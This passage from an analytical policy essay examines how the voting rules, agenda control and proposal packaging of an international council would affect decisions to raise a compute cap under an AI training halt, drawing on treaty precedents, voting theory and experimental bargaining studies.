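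The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states adopted by 122 votes to one in 2017, has a similar rule without the waiting period. Its parties have held three meetings and adopted every decision by consensus. They may agree with one another more, since no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. But an objector also knows that the others would probably be willing to vote.

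The voting rule a council falls back on when consensus fails can determine what its members agree to by consensus. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP. Eight of the council's 15 members want to raise it to 10^27, two would accept at most 10^26, and five would accept at most 10^25. If a single objection defeats a proposal, the eight can get no more than 10^25. If the council can fall back on a two-thirds vote, the eight need two more votes and can get 10^26. If it can fall back on a simple majority, they can get 10^27 by waiting for the vote, and will make concessions only if they care about the other seven's goodwill.

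| Body | If a member objects to a proposal |
|---|---|
| WTO, most decisions | Members may vote, but hardly ever do |
| WTO, adding an agreement that binds only some members | It fails |
| Seabed council, where consensus is required | Conciliation, then it fails if the objection remains |
| NPT review conference | 48 hours' delay, then a two-thirds vote |
| Parties to the nuclear weapons ban | A two-thirds vote |
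| *If Anyone Builds It* draft | A simple majority vote after 24 hours |
| MIRI agreement, relaxing the limits | It fails |

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft has the lowest fallback threshold in the table and one of the shortest waits. A delegate might not even get new instructions from home within the 24 hours. Under the draft, the Director-General should seek consensus, but a majority that wants a higher cap has little reason to help. The fixed limit does make it clear when efforts at consensus have been exhausted. Neither the NPT conferences nor the parties to the nuclear ban define that point, which gives the presiding officer a good deal of discretion and objectors something to argue about.

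A treaty could keep the 24-hour limit for emergency cuts to the cap and allow several months of talks before a vote to raise it. Each extra month of talks would prolong a needless halt by at most a month. The treaty could also set a higher fallback threshold for increases, so that the majority would have to negotiate during those months.

Even with a fallback vote, the United States and China would each keep a veto on the MIRI agreement's initial council of two, because one vote against one is not a majority. Objecting would also be diplomatically easier there, since no group of other members could isolate the objector, though neither government could leave it to a third to object. A chair from one of the two governments could not do what Espinosa did, because declaring consensus over the other government's objection would in practice mean that one side had decided alone.

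### Would consensus keep states in the agreement?

Defenders of consensus argue that a decision is worth little unless every state that can defeat it in practice has accepted it. Negotiators sought consensus on the Law of the Sea convention for years, until the United States called for a vote in 1982 and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. It has never joined the convention, and in 1994 other states rewrote the rules on seabed mining largely to meet the objections of industrial countries. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, so in 1996 other states took the text to the UN General Assembly and adopted it by vote. The treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including India.

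Both of these votes created new obligations, which a losing state could refuse to accept, whereas a vote to lift a halt removes an obligation. If the council raises the cap from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a cautious government that voted no can keep its own companies at 10^24 and doesn't have to do anything it objects to. Its compliance depends on whether it continues to observe the new cap, admit inspectors and report its chips.

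If other governments voted to end the halt over its objection, a cautious government with many chips might stop complying. It could conclude that the others had begun a race, and try to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before they did. Its consent to lifting the halt is therefore valuable. But a government without large chip clusters couldn't exceed 10^26 FLOP even if it wanted to, so the need for compliance is a reason to seek the consent of a few governments rather than all of them. Smaller governments may deserve a veto for other reasons, such as the danger their people would share.

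A consensus rule can also weaken compliance with the existing cap. If one cautious government blocks every increase for ten years, a government that wants to train larger models may cheat or leave, as Japan left the whaling commission. Consensus lowers the risk that a government will leave because the council has raised the cap, but raises the risk that one will leave because it hasn't. Which risk is greater depends on who has the chips and how many other members already think lifting the cap is safe.

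During the Law of the Sea negotiations, some delegations made a related argument about fairness. According to United Nations records, they could not see why two-thirds of the parties should be able to change a system without the consent of states whose agreement the negotiators had spent years seeking. A government that joined an AI halt because it expected a veto over lifting it could make the same argument, as could one that joined because the others had promised the halt would be temporary.

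### Pressure behind closed doors

Critics doubt that consensus protects weak states much. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), the legal scholar Richard Steinberg found that the results of bargaining over world trade rules mainly reflected the interests of the United States and the European Community, although every member can formally block a decision. In the 1990s the two powers left the old trade agreement and joined a new one that contained everything they had negotiated. A country that refused the new agreement would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Steinberg argued that powerful states keep the consensus rule because it makes such outcomes look like agreements between equals, and because other countries' objections show them what those countries will tolerate. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) adds that members differ in their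 ability to maintain a veto.

The United States and China could use the same threat against a halt. If both wanted a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they could threaten to leave the treaty together and start a new one with that cap. A small country that held out would face the danger of larger training runs anyway and lose its seat on the council. It would probably keep quiet, so two governments could resume training under a rule that seemed to give each of the fifteen a veto. The official record would show no objections, which outsiders might take as fifteen separate judgments that lifting the halt was safe.

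Steinberg's argument has less force when the great powers disagree. If the United States wanted to lift the halt and China didn't, neither could easily silence the other, and a small country with doubts could let China object for it. Powerful states that want to keep the status quo also don't need to conceal anything. They can simply refuse, as Russia could in Geneva. Consensus would therefore protect small countries least against premature resumption when the great powers had agreed to resume, and it would let any great power prolong the halt.

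A recorded vote would not remove the pressure, since governments can trade votes as well as silence, but it would make each government take a public position that its parliament and its own scientists could challenge. A council that preferred consensus could get some of the same benefit by requiring every member to publish its assessment of the evidence before the meeting. A government that had written that lifting the halt was dangerous, and then did not object, would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

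## Who writes the proposal, and what it bundles together

A council can only accept or reject the proposals it receives, so whoever writes them may have as much effect as the voting threshold on how far a halt loosens. A proposal can also combine a higher compute cap with provisions on other matters, such as inspections, chip exports or a share of the profits. States may then vote for the package even though most of them dislike the higher cap.

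### One proposal on one issue

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, study local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept it or fall back on an amount set by law. This official, the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. Residents can't hold out for the budget they would like best, because nobody else will propose it, so they accept any budget at least as good for them as the fallback.

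Suppose the compute cap is 10^24 FLOP and each state judges a cap by how many tenfold steps separate it from the one it prefers. If the pivotal state prefers 10^25, it finds 10^24 and 10^26 equally bad, so a setter who wants more than 10^25 can get up to 10^26. A higher voting threshold makes a more cautious state pivotal. If that state prefers 10^24.3, double the present cap, the setter can get up to 10^24.6, four times the present cap. In general, if the pivotal state wants to multiply the cap by some factor, the setter can multiply it by up to the square of that factor.

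The next table ranks a council's fifteen members from most eager to train to most cautious and lists invented preferences for the pivotal members.

| Votes needed | Increase the pivotal member prefers | Largest increase a keen setter can get |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15 | None | None |

The eighth member, in the middle of the council, wants a tenfold increase. Under simple majority it gets a hundredfold increase, which it likes no better than the present cap, and under unanimity it gets no increase. It does best with a threshold of ten votes. The voting rule thus affects which proposal the members vote on, an effect left out of the jury models in which unanimity performs badly. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that researchers had overlooked this effect and studied only how the rule affects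 whether a given proposal passes.

The example probably exaggerates the setter's power. A government that fears catastrophe would mind a cap that is ten times too high more than one that is ten times too low. If it minded twice as much, the limit under simple majority would fall from 10^26 to about 3 × 10^25. Romer and Rosenthal also consider only a single vote. A pivotal state that expected a better offer next year could refuse this year's. (The setter does best with one large jump here, since a pivotal state that prefers 10^25 would allow small steps only up to that point.)

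The setter can get a higher cap passed when the fallback is worse for the pivotal state. If the cap had fallen to 10^23, the same pivotal state would accept anything up to 10^27. A treaty that cut the cap every year to offset better training methods could therefore make a very large increase easier to pass, unless the states' preferred caps fell too. If the cap instead rose automatically to 10^24.5, the setter could get no more than 10^25.5. Romer and Rosenthal find that, for the same reason, most residents may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them. They suggest testing the model on Oregon's school districts, where the fallback varied widely because each board could spend an amount based on its 1916 budget, plus 6% a year, without a vote.

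A cautious setter creates the opposite problem. A Director-General who has the sole right to propose a higher cap, and does not want one, can keep the cap where it is whatever the voting threshold. A treaty could prevent this by letting a group of members, perhaps a third of the council, make their own proposal.

### Packages that lose to each other

When the cap is the only issue, members' preferred caps lie along a line, and no proposal can defeat the middle member's preferred cap under simple majority. With two issues, every possible outcome may lose to some other proposal. Suppose three states decide by majority whether to raise the cap and whether to allow more chip exports. One state hosts the leading developers, one wants to import chips, and one thinks either change is dangerous. The table shows how many units each would gain or lose compared with the present halt.

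| Package | Developer state | Importing state | Cautious state | Loses a majority vote to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both changes |
| Higher cap only | +3 | −1 | −1 | Present halt |
| More exports only | −1 | +3 | −1 | Present halt |
| Both changes | +2 | +2 | −2 | Either change alone |

Every package loses to another, so the result depends on which votes take place and when they stop. Suppose the developer state controls the agenda and wants only the higher cap. A direct vote on the cap would fail by two to one, so the developer state first proposes both changes, and the importing state helps to pass them. It then proposes to cancel the exports. The cautious state votes for this because it prefers a higher cap alone to both changes. If voting stops there, the developer state has what it wanted, although the other two states prefer the original halt.

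McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such a route almost always exists. The theorem applies to majority votes between pairs of packages covering two or more issues, where each voter chooses the package closer to its own ideal. Unless the voters' ideals balance one another almost perfectly, a series of these votes can lead from any package to any other. An agenda setter could, in principle, take a council from the present halt to a cap of 10^28 without inspections, with a majority in favour at each step. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, reached much the same result with weaker assumptions about preferences. The route can even end at a package that every voter likes less than another available package.

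In practice, an agenda setter would have to know what every government wanted and call so many votes that it would look suspicious. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably produce outcomes near the centre. Some control is still realistic. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda appears to be enough on its own to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was.

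Governments can also look ahead. *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) shows that majority rule becomes more stable if voters reject a change that would lead to a worse outcome for them. In the example, the importing state would vote against both changes if it expected the developer state to cancel the exports afterwards. The halt would then stay in place, and the two states would miss a bargain that could have benefited both.

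### What a supermajority repairs

Suppose the council has fifteen members, five of each kind. Any two groups together have ten votes, which is enough under a two-thirds rule, so the packages still defeat one another in a circle. If a change needs eleven votes, the circle stops, because two groups can't pass anything without a vote from the third.

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the general threshold. For d issues, there is always at least one package that no other can defeat if the threshold is above d/(d + 1) of the voters, and at any lower threshold some set of preferences leaves none. The theorem makes three assumptions:

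- Each issue has a limited, continuous range of options, and any mixture of two possible packages is also possible.
- A state that prefers two packages to a third also prefers any mixture of the two to the third.
- A tiny change in a package never causes a sudden jump in how a state ranks it.

The guarantee holds regardless of how similar the states are. On a council of fifteen, it requires eight votes for one issue, eleven for two, twelve for three (more than three-quarters) and thirteen for four. If the council instead chooses from a short list of T fixed packages, the threshold must be above (T − 1)/T for the guarantee to hold however the members rank them.

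Dividing profits can add many issues at once. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, give the example of a cake: however it is divided, all but one of the people could take the remaining person's slice and share it among themselves. If a package sets a separate share of the revenue for each of fifteen states, the shares alone count as fourteen issues, and only unanimity guarantees a stable result. A formula fixed in advance, such as shares by population, would leave only one issue, the total to be shared.

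A much lower threshold works if voters' attitudes are similar enough. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) proves that requiring a 64% majority then eliminates all cycles, however many issues there are. Roughly, the proof assumes that when two voters agree on which of two packages is better, anyone whose outlook lies between theirs agrees too, and that opinions spread out smoothly instead of forming separate camps. On a council of fifteen, 64% means ten votes. But three camps of five don't meet the second condition, and requiring ten votes did not prevent the cycle in the example. The theorem is a better guide for a conference of 193 states, where 64% is 124 votes, provided those states don't vote in blocs.

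Neither theorem shows that an unbeaten package is a good one. In the example, the present halt is unbeaten when the threshold is eleven votes. The higher cap alone is also unbeaten if the council has already adopted it, because the ten members who want to cancel it are one vote short. A threshold high enough to prevent circles also tends to preserve whatever is already in force.

Majorities may be more stable in practice than these theorems suggest. Crès and Tvede argue that this is partly because people often can't rank every pair of options, or favour the status quo when unsure. In their model, if each voter's preferred changes all lie within 45 degrees of a single direction, some package is unbeaten under simple majority, however many issues there are. Voters who can rank every pair may prefer changes up to 90 degrees away. In the example, if the developer and importing states voted only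 for changes worth more than two units to them, the package with both changes would fail. That would end the circle, but the halt would stay in place.

### The Director-General's proposals

Either government on the MIRI agreement's initial council can veto the Director-General's proposals, so the more cautious one is pivotal. If the United States preferred a cap of 10^25 and China preferred 10^24.3, a Director-General who wanted a higher cap could get 10^24.6. In the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the eighth of fifteen members is pivotal when everyone votes. If that member preferred 10^25, the Director-General could get 10^26.

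The MIRI agreement gives its Director-General less power than Romer and Rosenthal's official has, because the two governments can also revise the agreement themselves by consensus. They appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the appointee. But the draft requires consensus for all proactive council decisions, presumably including recall, so a government that liked the Director-General's proposals could block a recall until the term ended.

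Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's official, the Director-General can also change the fallback temporarily. After an emergency cut, a government eager to resume training might accept a poor offer to get the cap raised again. This threat is weak, though, because the cut lapses after thirty days.

The draft doesn't limit a proposal to one subject. The Director-General could combine a higher cap with looser rules on which chip clusters need monitoring, or with permission for medical AI training runs above the cap. A council of fifteen that decides by simple majority could replace one package with a second, the second with a third, and the third with the first, in which case the order of votes would matter a great deal. This can't happen when two governments each hold a veto, because every change must suit both.

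### Separate votes, amendments and rival proposals

Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers the most direct remedy, voting on one issue at a time. In the three-state example, the higher cap and the exports would each fail by two to one. This gives a stable result but prevents the trade between the developer and importing states. They could promise to support each other's proposals, but whichever state got its change first would gain by breaking its promise.

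Another remedy is to let members amend a package before a final vote between it and the present halt. Suppose the package contains both the higher cap and the exports, and the cautious state proposes to remove the exports. The developer state likes the higher cap alone even better than the package, so it may support the amendment. But the halt would then beat the higher cap alone in the final vote. If the developer state foresees this, it rejects the amendment and the original package passes.

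| Procedure, under simple majority | Members consider only the current vote | Members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One package, no amendments | Both changes pass | Both changes pass |
| A separate vote on each issue | The halt stays | The halt stays |
| Amendments, then a final vote against the halt | The halt stays | Both changes pass |
| New proposals after each decision, without limit | No settled result | The halt stays |

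A final vote between the amended text and the original halt is a useful safeguard even when members don't look ahead. In the earlier example, the developer state got its higher cap only because the council first adopted both changes, after which the original halt was no longer an option. If the council may adopt only one text per session, and that text must win the full threshold against the treaty as it stood at the start, no sequence of amendments can produce a result that most members think is worse than the halt they began with.

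Rival proposals work best on a single issue. Under simple majority, if one member proposes 10^26 and another 10^25, a middle member that prefers 10^25 will choose the second, and the setter loses its advantage. Rival proposals help less when the final vote needs a supermajority. Suppose a simple majority chooses among the rivals and the winner then needs twelve votes. The middle member will choose the proposal closest to 10^25 that the twelfth member will still accept. That is 10^24.6, which is also the most a keen setter could get. With several issues, rival proposals also give members more ways to break up one another's bargains.

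### When a package helps

Some subjects belong in the same proposal because one makes the other safer. Suppose a proposal needs ten votes on a council of fifteen. Ten members support a higher cap, but five of them only if inspections also increase. If the council votes on the cap first and all ten support it, the proposal for more inspections may then get only nine votes. The council would have raised the cap without the added inspections that half of its supporters considered essential. A combined vote avoids this, as does a rule that the higher cap takes effect only after the added inspections begin.

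Payments are harder to judge, because they can change a state's vote without making training any safer. In the three-state example, the package with both changes produces four units of gain and two of loss. If the cautious state lost three units from each change instead of one, the total loss would exceed the total gain. The other two states would still pass the package under simple majority, because the outcome under that rule doesn't depend on how much the cautious state loses.

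A higher threshold forces the supporters to compensate some of the losers, though perhaps only a few. With five states of each kind and a threshold of eleven, the ten supporters need one cautious state's vote. If each cautious state would lose six units, the supporters could offer one of them slightly more than six from their combined gain of twenty and give the other four nothing.

Yet the right payment can make a vote a better indication of whether lifting the halt is safe. Suppose a few governments would always oppose lifting the halt because doing so would hurt their industries. If a package exactly covered their losses, they would have no reason to vote on anything but the evidence about safety. But if it paid them so much that they would support lifting the halt whatever the evidence, dangerous proposals would pass more easily.

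A treaty could try to avoid overpaying by compensating each state only for what it loses when the halt is lifted, whether it votes for or against. A government that voted no would still be paid if the proposal passed, so nobody could use the payment to reward a yes vote. But states would exaggerate their losses, and nobody could calculate them exactly.

The council could also agree on the payments before it considered the evidence. It would first decide how to share the benefits if it later found that raising the cap was safe, and then vote on safety alone. A government could then demand a larger share in return for its safety vote only if the others were willing to reopen the first agreement. But states that had been promised generous shares would have an interest in voting to lift the halt, which is another reason not to pay states more than their losses.

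The danger also depends on what states are offered for their votes. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states to the agreement with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The same benefits could persuade states to support a higher cap, and access to existing models in inspected data centres would add little danger. Giving states chips would be riskier, because a state that left the agreement could use them for training. A proposal that raised the cap and offered chips for votes would increase the danger in two ways, and the states with the strongest reason to object might be the ones receiving the chips.

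## What formal decision rules do in intergovernmental organisations

Several of the models predict that a council needing unanimity would hardly ever lift a halt, because one mistaken or self-interested member could block the decision. Nobody can test this on a real halt, but political scientists have measured how much other international organisations decide under different voting rules, and economists have assigned the same rules to volunteers bargaining over money.

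### Which organisations give up the veto

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2004, 44% of these organisations used majority voting, 18% weighted voting, and 35% unanimity or consensus. A consensus rule like the MIRI agreement's is therefore common, but in most organisations a member can be outvoted.

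*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) uses a finer measure, called pooling, to score 76 organisations for each year from 1950 to 2010. The score is lowest where every state keeps a veto and rises as states let majorities decide. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) explains the differences by two factors. Vetoes make cooperation harder in organisations with many members, but governments want to keep them where a decision could hurt them at home. A halt council would be small and its decisions would matter greatly to voters and industries, so both factors would favour vetoes.

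The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that vetoes are also more common where the founding members differ widely in power. Treaties that give members a veto have less need for an exit clause, and vice versa. The drafters of an AI halt would want to make leaving difficult, so they should expect governments to ask for vetoes instead.

Pooling has risen over time, but Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 organisations and finds a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. She argues that this has made decisions more opaque. The two trends are compatible if organisations replace a strict veto with a requirement to seek consensus first and vote if that fails, the kind of rule in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft.

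These patterns make simple comparisons misleading. A small organisation that handles sensitive matters might decide less than a large one that handles routine matters, even if both had the same voting rule.

### Thirty organisations over three decades

Sommerer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each organisation with its own past. They drew a stratified random sample of 30 organisations, half global and half regional, and counted the decisions each one's main body adopted every year from 1980 to 2011. The EU adopted several hundred a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. One index compares a year's output with the average of all earlier years, and another with the previous three years. On both, 1 means no change.

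The analysis of how the indices varied with the pooling score covers 579 organisation-years. It allows for permanent differences between organisations, events that affected all of them in a given year, and changes in factors such as membership and staff. A rise in the pooling score from 0.12 to 0.37, the middle half of the range, is associated with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term index, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.26 based on the standard error.

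The index uses logarithms, so a rise of 0.14 doesn't mean 14% more decisions. If the index is a ratio of logged counts, as the description suggests, a body that had averaged twelve decisions a year would adopt about seventeen, with a confidence interval from just under thirteen to about twenty-three.

The same change in pooling has no clear effect on the short-term index, raising it by about 0.07 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.21. Extending majority voting may even lower output at first in organisations whose pooling score is below about 0.36, according to a model that lets a reform's effect depend on the organisation's starting point. Sommerer and colleagues give the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991 as an example of a reform in an organisation dominated by consensus. A halt council that switched to majority voting after years of deadlock might therefore have to wait for the benefit, though the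 estimate is only just statistically significant.

Pooling also has a larger effect where scientific experts, companies and campaign groups have more access to the organisation. An increase in pooling from 0.12 to 0.37 raises the long-term index by about 0.06 where their access is low (a score of 0.17) and by about 0.22 where it is high (0.74). Sommerer and colleagues suggest that these outsiders supply information and resources, which a single state can block when it has a veto. This is some reason to combine majority voting with independent evaluators for a halt.

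The long-term result holds without the UN and the EU, or without the years before the end of the Cold War. But it loses statistical significance without the adjustment for events common to all organisations. It also disappears when the effect of pooling is allowed to depend on how much authority states give to independent officials. More than two-thirds of the reforms in the data changed at least two of three features (voting rules, officials' authority and outsiders' access) at once, so their effects are hard to separate.

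States that have begun to agree more may both adopt more decisions and feel safe enough to give up their vetoes, which would make majority voting look more productive than it is. Agreement can raise output even without a change in the voting rule. The UN Security Council's output grew in the 1990s because the great powers used their vetoes less, though they still had them.

### The European Union

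The EU is the closest comparison over time, because its governments have moved one area of law after another from unanimity to qualified majority voting. When the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the EU's pooling score rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Sommerer and colleagues say their model predicts a rise of 0.05 in the long-term index, although their main coefficient implies only about 0.03. The index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011. That fits either prediction, but a one-year change in one organisation could have many other explanations.

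Most research on the EU measures how quickly a proposal becomes law, rather than how many laws pass. Golub argued in 2008 that majority voting speeds up decisions because more combinations of governments can pass a proposal. According to Sommerer and colleagues, König found in 2007 that this gain shrank because the reforms that extended majority voting also gave more power to the European Parliament. Governments then needed the agreement of Parliament as well, which often wanted something different.

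Researchers who study the same laws can therefore reach different conclusions about reform. Those who compare the EU before and after a treaty measure the combined effect of easier voting among governments and harder bargaining with Parliament, and may find little or no gain. They may find that majority voting helped if they separate the two changes. The second comparison is more useful for a halt council, which would have no parliament, but a council that needed separate approval from a safety agency would face some of the same delay.

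The choice of which matters stay under unanimity can distort the comparison even more. Suppose easy laws take one year and hard laws take three, whatever the voting rule. If governments use majority voting for the easy laws and unanimity for the hard ones, majority voting will look three times as fast. EU governments have kept unanimity for some of their most contentious decisions, including most sanctions, so raw averages probably make unanimity look slower than it is.

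Researchers who study speed must also decide how to treat proposals that never pass. If they include only adopted laws, they leave out the worst deadlocks, which makes unanimity look faster than it is. The two errors work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

An experimenter can remove the problem of choice by assigning the rule. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, recruited 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. Half of the students needed two of the three votes to pass a division, and half needed all three. Each time a group failed to agree, the money shrank by a tenth. The students played fifteen times with changing partners.

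On the first vote, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The reported test implies a 95% interval of about 1 to 33 percentage points for the difference. Miller and Vanberg warn that the test may overstate the statistical significance of this difference because it treats votes by the same people as independent.

Needing a third vote was only part of the reason, because individual students were also harder to please under unanimity. When offered a share that was just enough in theory, 64% rejected it under unanimity, compared with 48% under majority rule. A student who refused under majority rule risked getting nothing from the next proposal, while under unanimity nobody could leave them out. This protection also made the results fairer. Under majority rule, 78% of proposals in the last ten games gave one person nothing, but almost every proposal under unanimity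 gave each person at least 30%.

This supports Buchanan and Tullock's claim that people hold out more when every vote is essential. They also expected holding out to get worse in larger groups. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) tested this by comparing groups of three and seven, with 101 students in all. This time, each failed vote halved the money. The table shows the results of both experiments, with 95% confidence intervals where the researchers give them. The last column assumes that later votes pass as often as the first.

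| Group size and loss per failed vote | Pass under majority rule | Pass under unanimity | Extra votes needed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, one-tenth | 87% | 70% | 24% |
| Three people, half | 88% (84–91%) | 74% (69–79%) | 19% |
| Seven people, half | 75% (71–79%) | 67% (62–71%) | 12% |

Larger groups failed more often under both rules. The gap between the rules shrank from 14 points to 8, although this change could be due to chance. When Miller and Vanberg allowed for possible similarities among students in the same session, the effect of unanimity itself was only borderline statistically significant. Compared with these results, the invented decision costs in the earlier example seem to rise far too steeply, since they were fifteen times as high under unanimity as under simple majority. However, real governments could hold out for much longer than students with an hour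 to spend.

Time spent talking also counts as delay. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), groups could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end with no proposal. Groups talked for longer under unanimity, even though doing so put their own money at risk.

Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) show in *Legislative bargaining with private information* that when members don't know how much the others would lose if talks failed, a member whose vote is essential may refuse a good offer to seem hard to satisfy, in the hope of a better one. In an experiment published the same year, they found this behaviour under unanimity, where agreement was less likely than under majority rule. The results under majority rule only partly matched the theory. A government that privately wanted to lift a halt could similarly vote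 no at first to win concessions, and the others could mistake its vote for a warning about safety.

### When it pays to wait

In most of these experiments, any delay is a loss. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) study a case in which waiting gives the group more on average. They placed 288 students in groups of three, which could divide $24 at once or wait. After each failed round, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone. If it continued, the group had an even chance of finding a larger sum, which was $48 in one version and $96 in the other.

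| Larger sum | Wait when only $24 is available, majority rule | Wait when only $24 is available, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| $48 | 54% | 80% |
| $96 | 73% | 95% |

Groups that needed only two votes settled too early more often, and both differences are highly significant. Under majority rule, a student with a share of $24 might get nothing from a later $48, so two students had a reason to take what they could at the third's expense. In the $48 version, equal divisions of the small sum failed 43% of the time under unanimity and 4% under majority rule.

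Once the larger sum arrived, the groups nearly always agreed immediately. In the $48 version, they failed to 9% of the time under unanimity and 2% under majority rule, a difference that could easily be chance. In the $96 version, the figures were 3% and 4%. Unanimity therefore prevented many early settlements but caused little extra delay after the larger sum arrived.

This is the best experimental evidence for requiring unanimity to lift a halt, but it leaves out the hardest part of the decision, which is judging whether lifting is safe. Every student could see whether the group had $24 or $96, whereas council members could honestly disagree about safety long after it had become safe to lift the halt. The students also gained nothing if they failed to agree, while some governments might profit from the halt for as long as it lasted.

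### Choosing a rule, and not using it

Members of real organisations choose a voting rule with its effects in mind, which complicates even careful studies of how rules perform. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, observed this choice directly by letting groups select their own voting rules. Groups tended to pick less restrictive rules when reaching agreement was costly and being outvoted did little harm. Less restrictive rules were also associated with higher group profits. If governments behave similarly, organisations will mostly use majority voting where it works well, and their record will exaggerate how well it would work for a council whose members had much more to lose.

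Members may also leave a majority rule unused, as they do at the WTO and the NPT review conferences. A study that classifies organisations by their formal rules counts these bodies as having given up some vetoes, although in practice each member can still block most decisions. Such a study therefore understates the effect majority voting would have if members used it.

The number of decisions an organisation makes doesn't show whether they were good or bad, or whether they were routine resolutions or as consequential as ending a halt. Suppose a council of fifteen independent members, each right 70% of the time, considers equal numbers of safe and dangerous proposals. If it lowered its threshold from eleven votes to eight, the share of proposals that passed would rise from 26% to 50%. By the measures used for international organisations, the council would be performing almost twice as well.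 But one in twenty of the proposals it passed would be dangerous, up from about one in 770.

### What a halt council could expect

A council that replaced a veto with majority voting might pass no more proposals than before if its members kept seeking everyone's agreement. The laboratory results suggest that a proposal would be 12% to 24% more likely to pass at each vote. The long-term estimate for international organisations is higher, at about 40% more decisions for a body that had averaged twelve a year, and the top of its confidence interval is about 90%.

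Suppose a justified proposal has a one-in-five chance of passing at each annual vote under the stricter rule, and so takes five years on average to pass. The table applies these gains to that one-in-five chance.

| Effect of more majority voting | Average time to pass |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| Smallest laboratory gain, 12% | 4.5 years |
| Largest laboratory gain, 24% | 4 years |
| Estimate for organisations, 40% | 3.6 years |
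| Top of the interval for organisations, 90% | 2.6 years |

It seems reasonable to expect a saving of between six months and a year and a half, and two and a half years is possible. These figures are averages over many ordinary decisions and small sums of money, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if a government were determined to block every proposal. Under unanimity, such a government could permanently prevent a decision that would otherwise take five years. A threshold that it couldn't block alone would then save far more time than the table indicates.

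None of these studies can identify the best supermajority. The pooling score combines the rules for many kinds of decision, so a move from 0.12 to 0.37 does not correspond to any particular change in threshold. In a group of three, simple majority and two-thirds both require two votes, and even the experiment with seven people tested only simple majority and unanimity. The evidence on delay can therefore help decide whether each member should have a veto, but not whether a council of fifteen should require ten votes or twelve.

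It also can't show whether the faster rule would be worth its risks. With R = 100 and an even prior, raising a safe proposal's chance of passing a single vote from 20% to 28% is worthwhile only if a dangerous proposal's chance rises by less than 0.08 percentage points, or one in 1,250. A sample of 579 organisation-years would be too small to reliably detect such a small difference, even if someone had recorded which decisions were mistakes.
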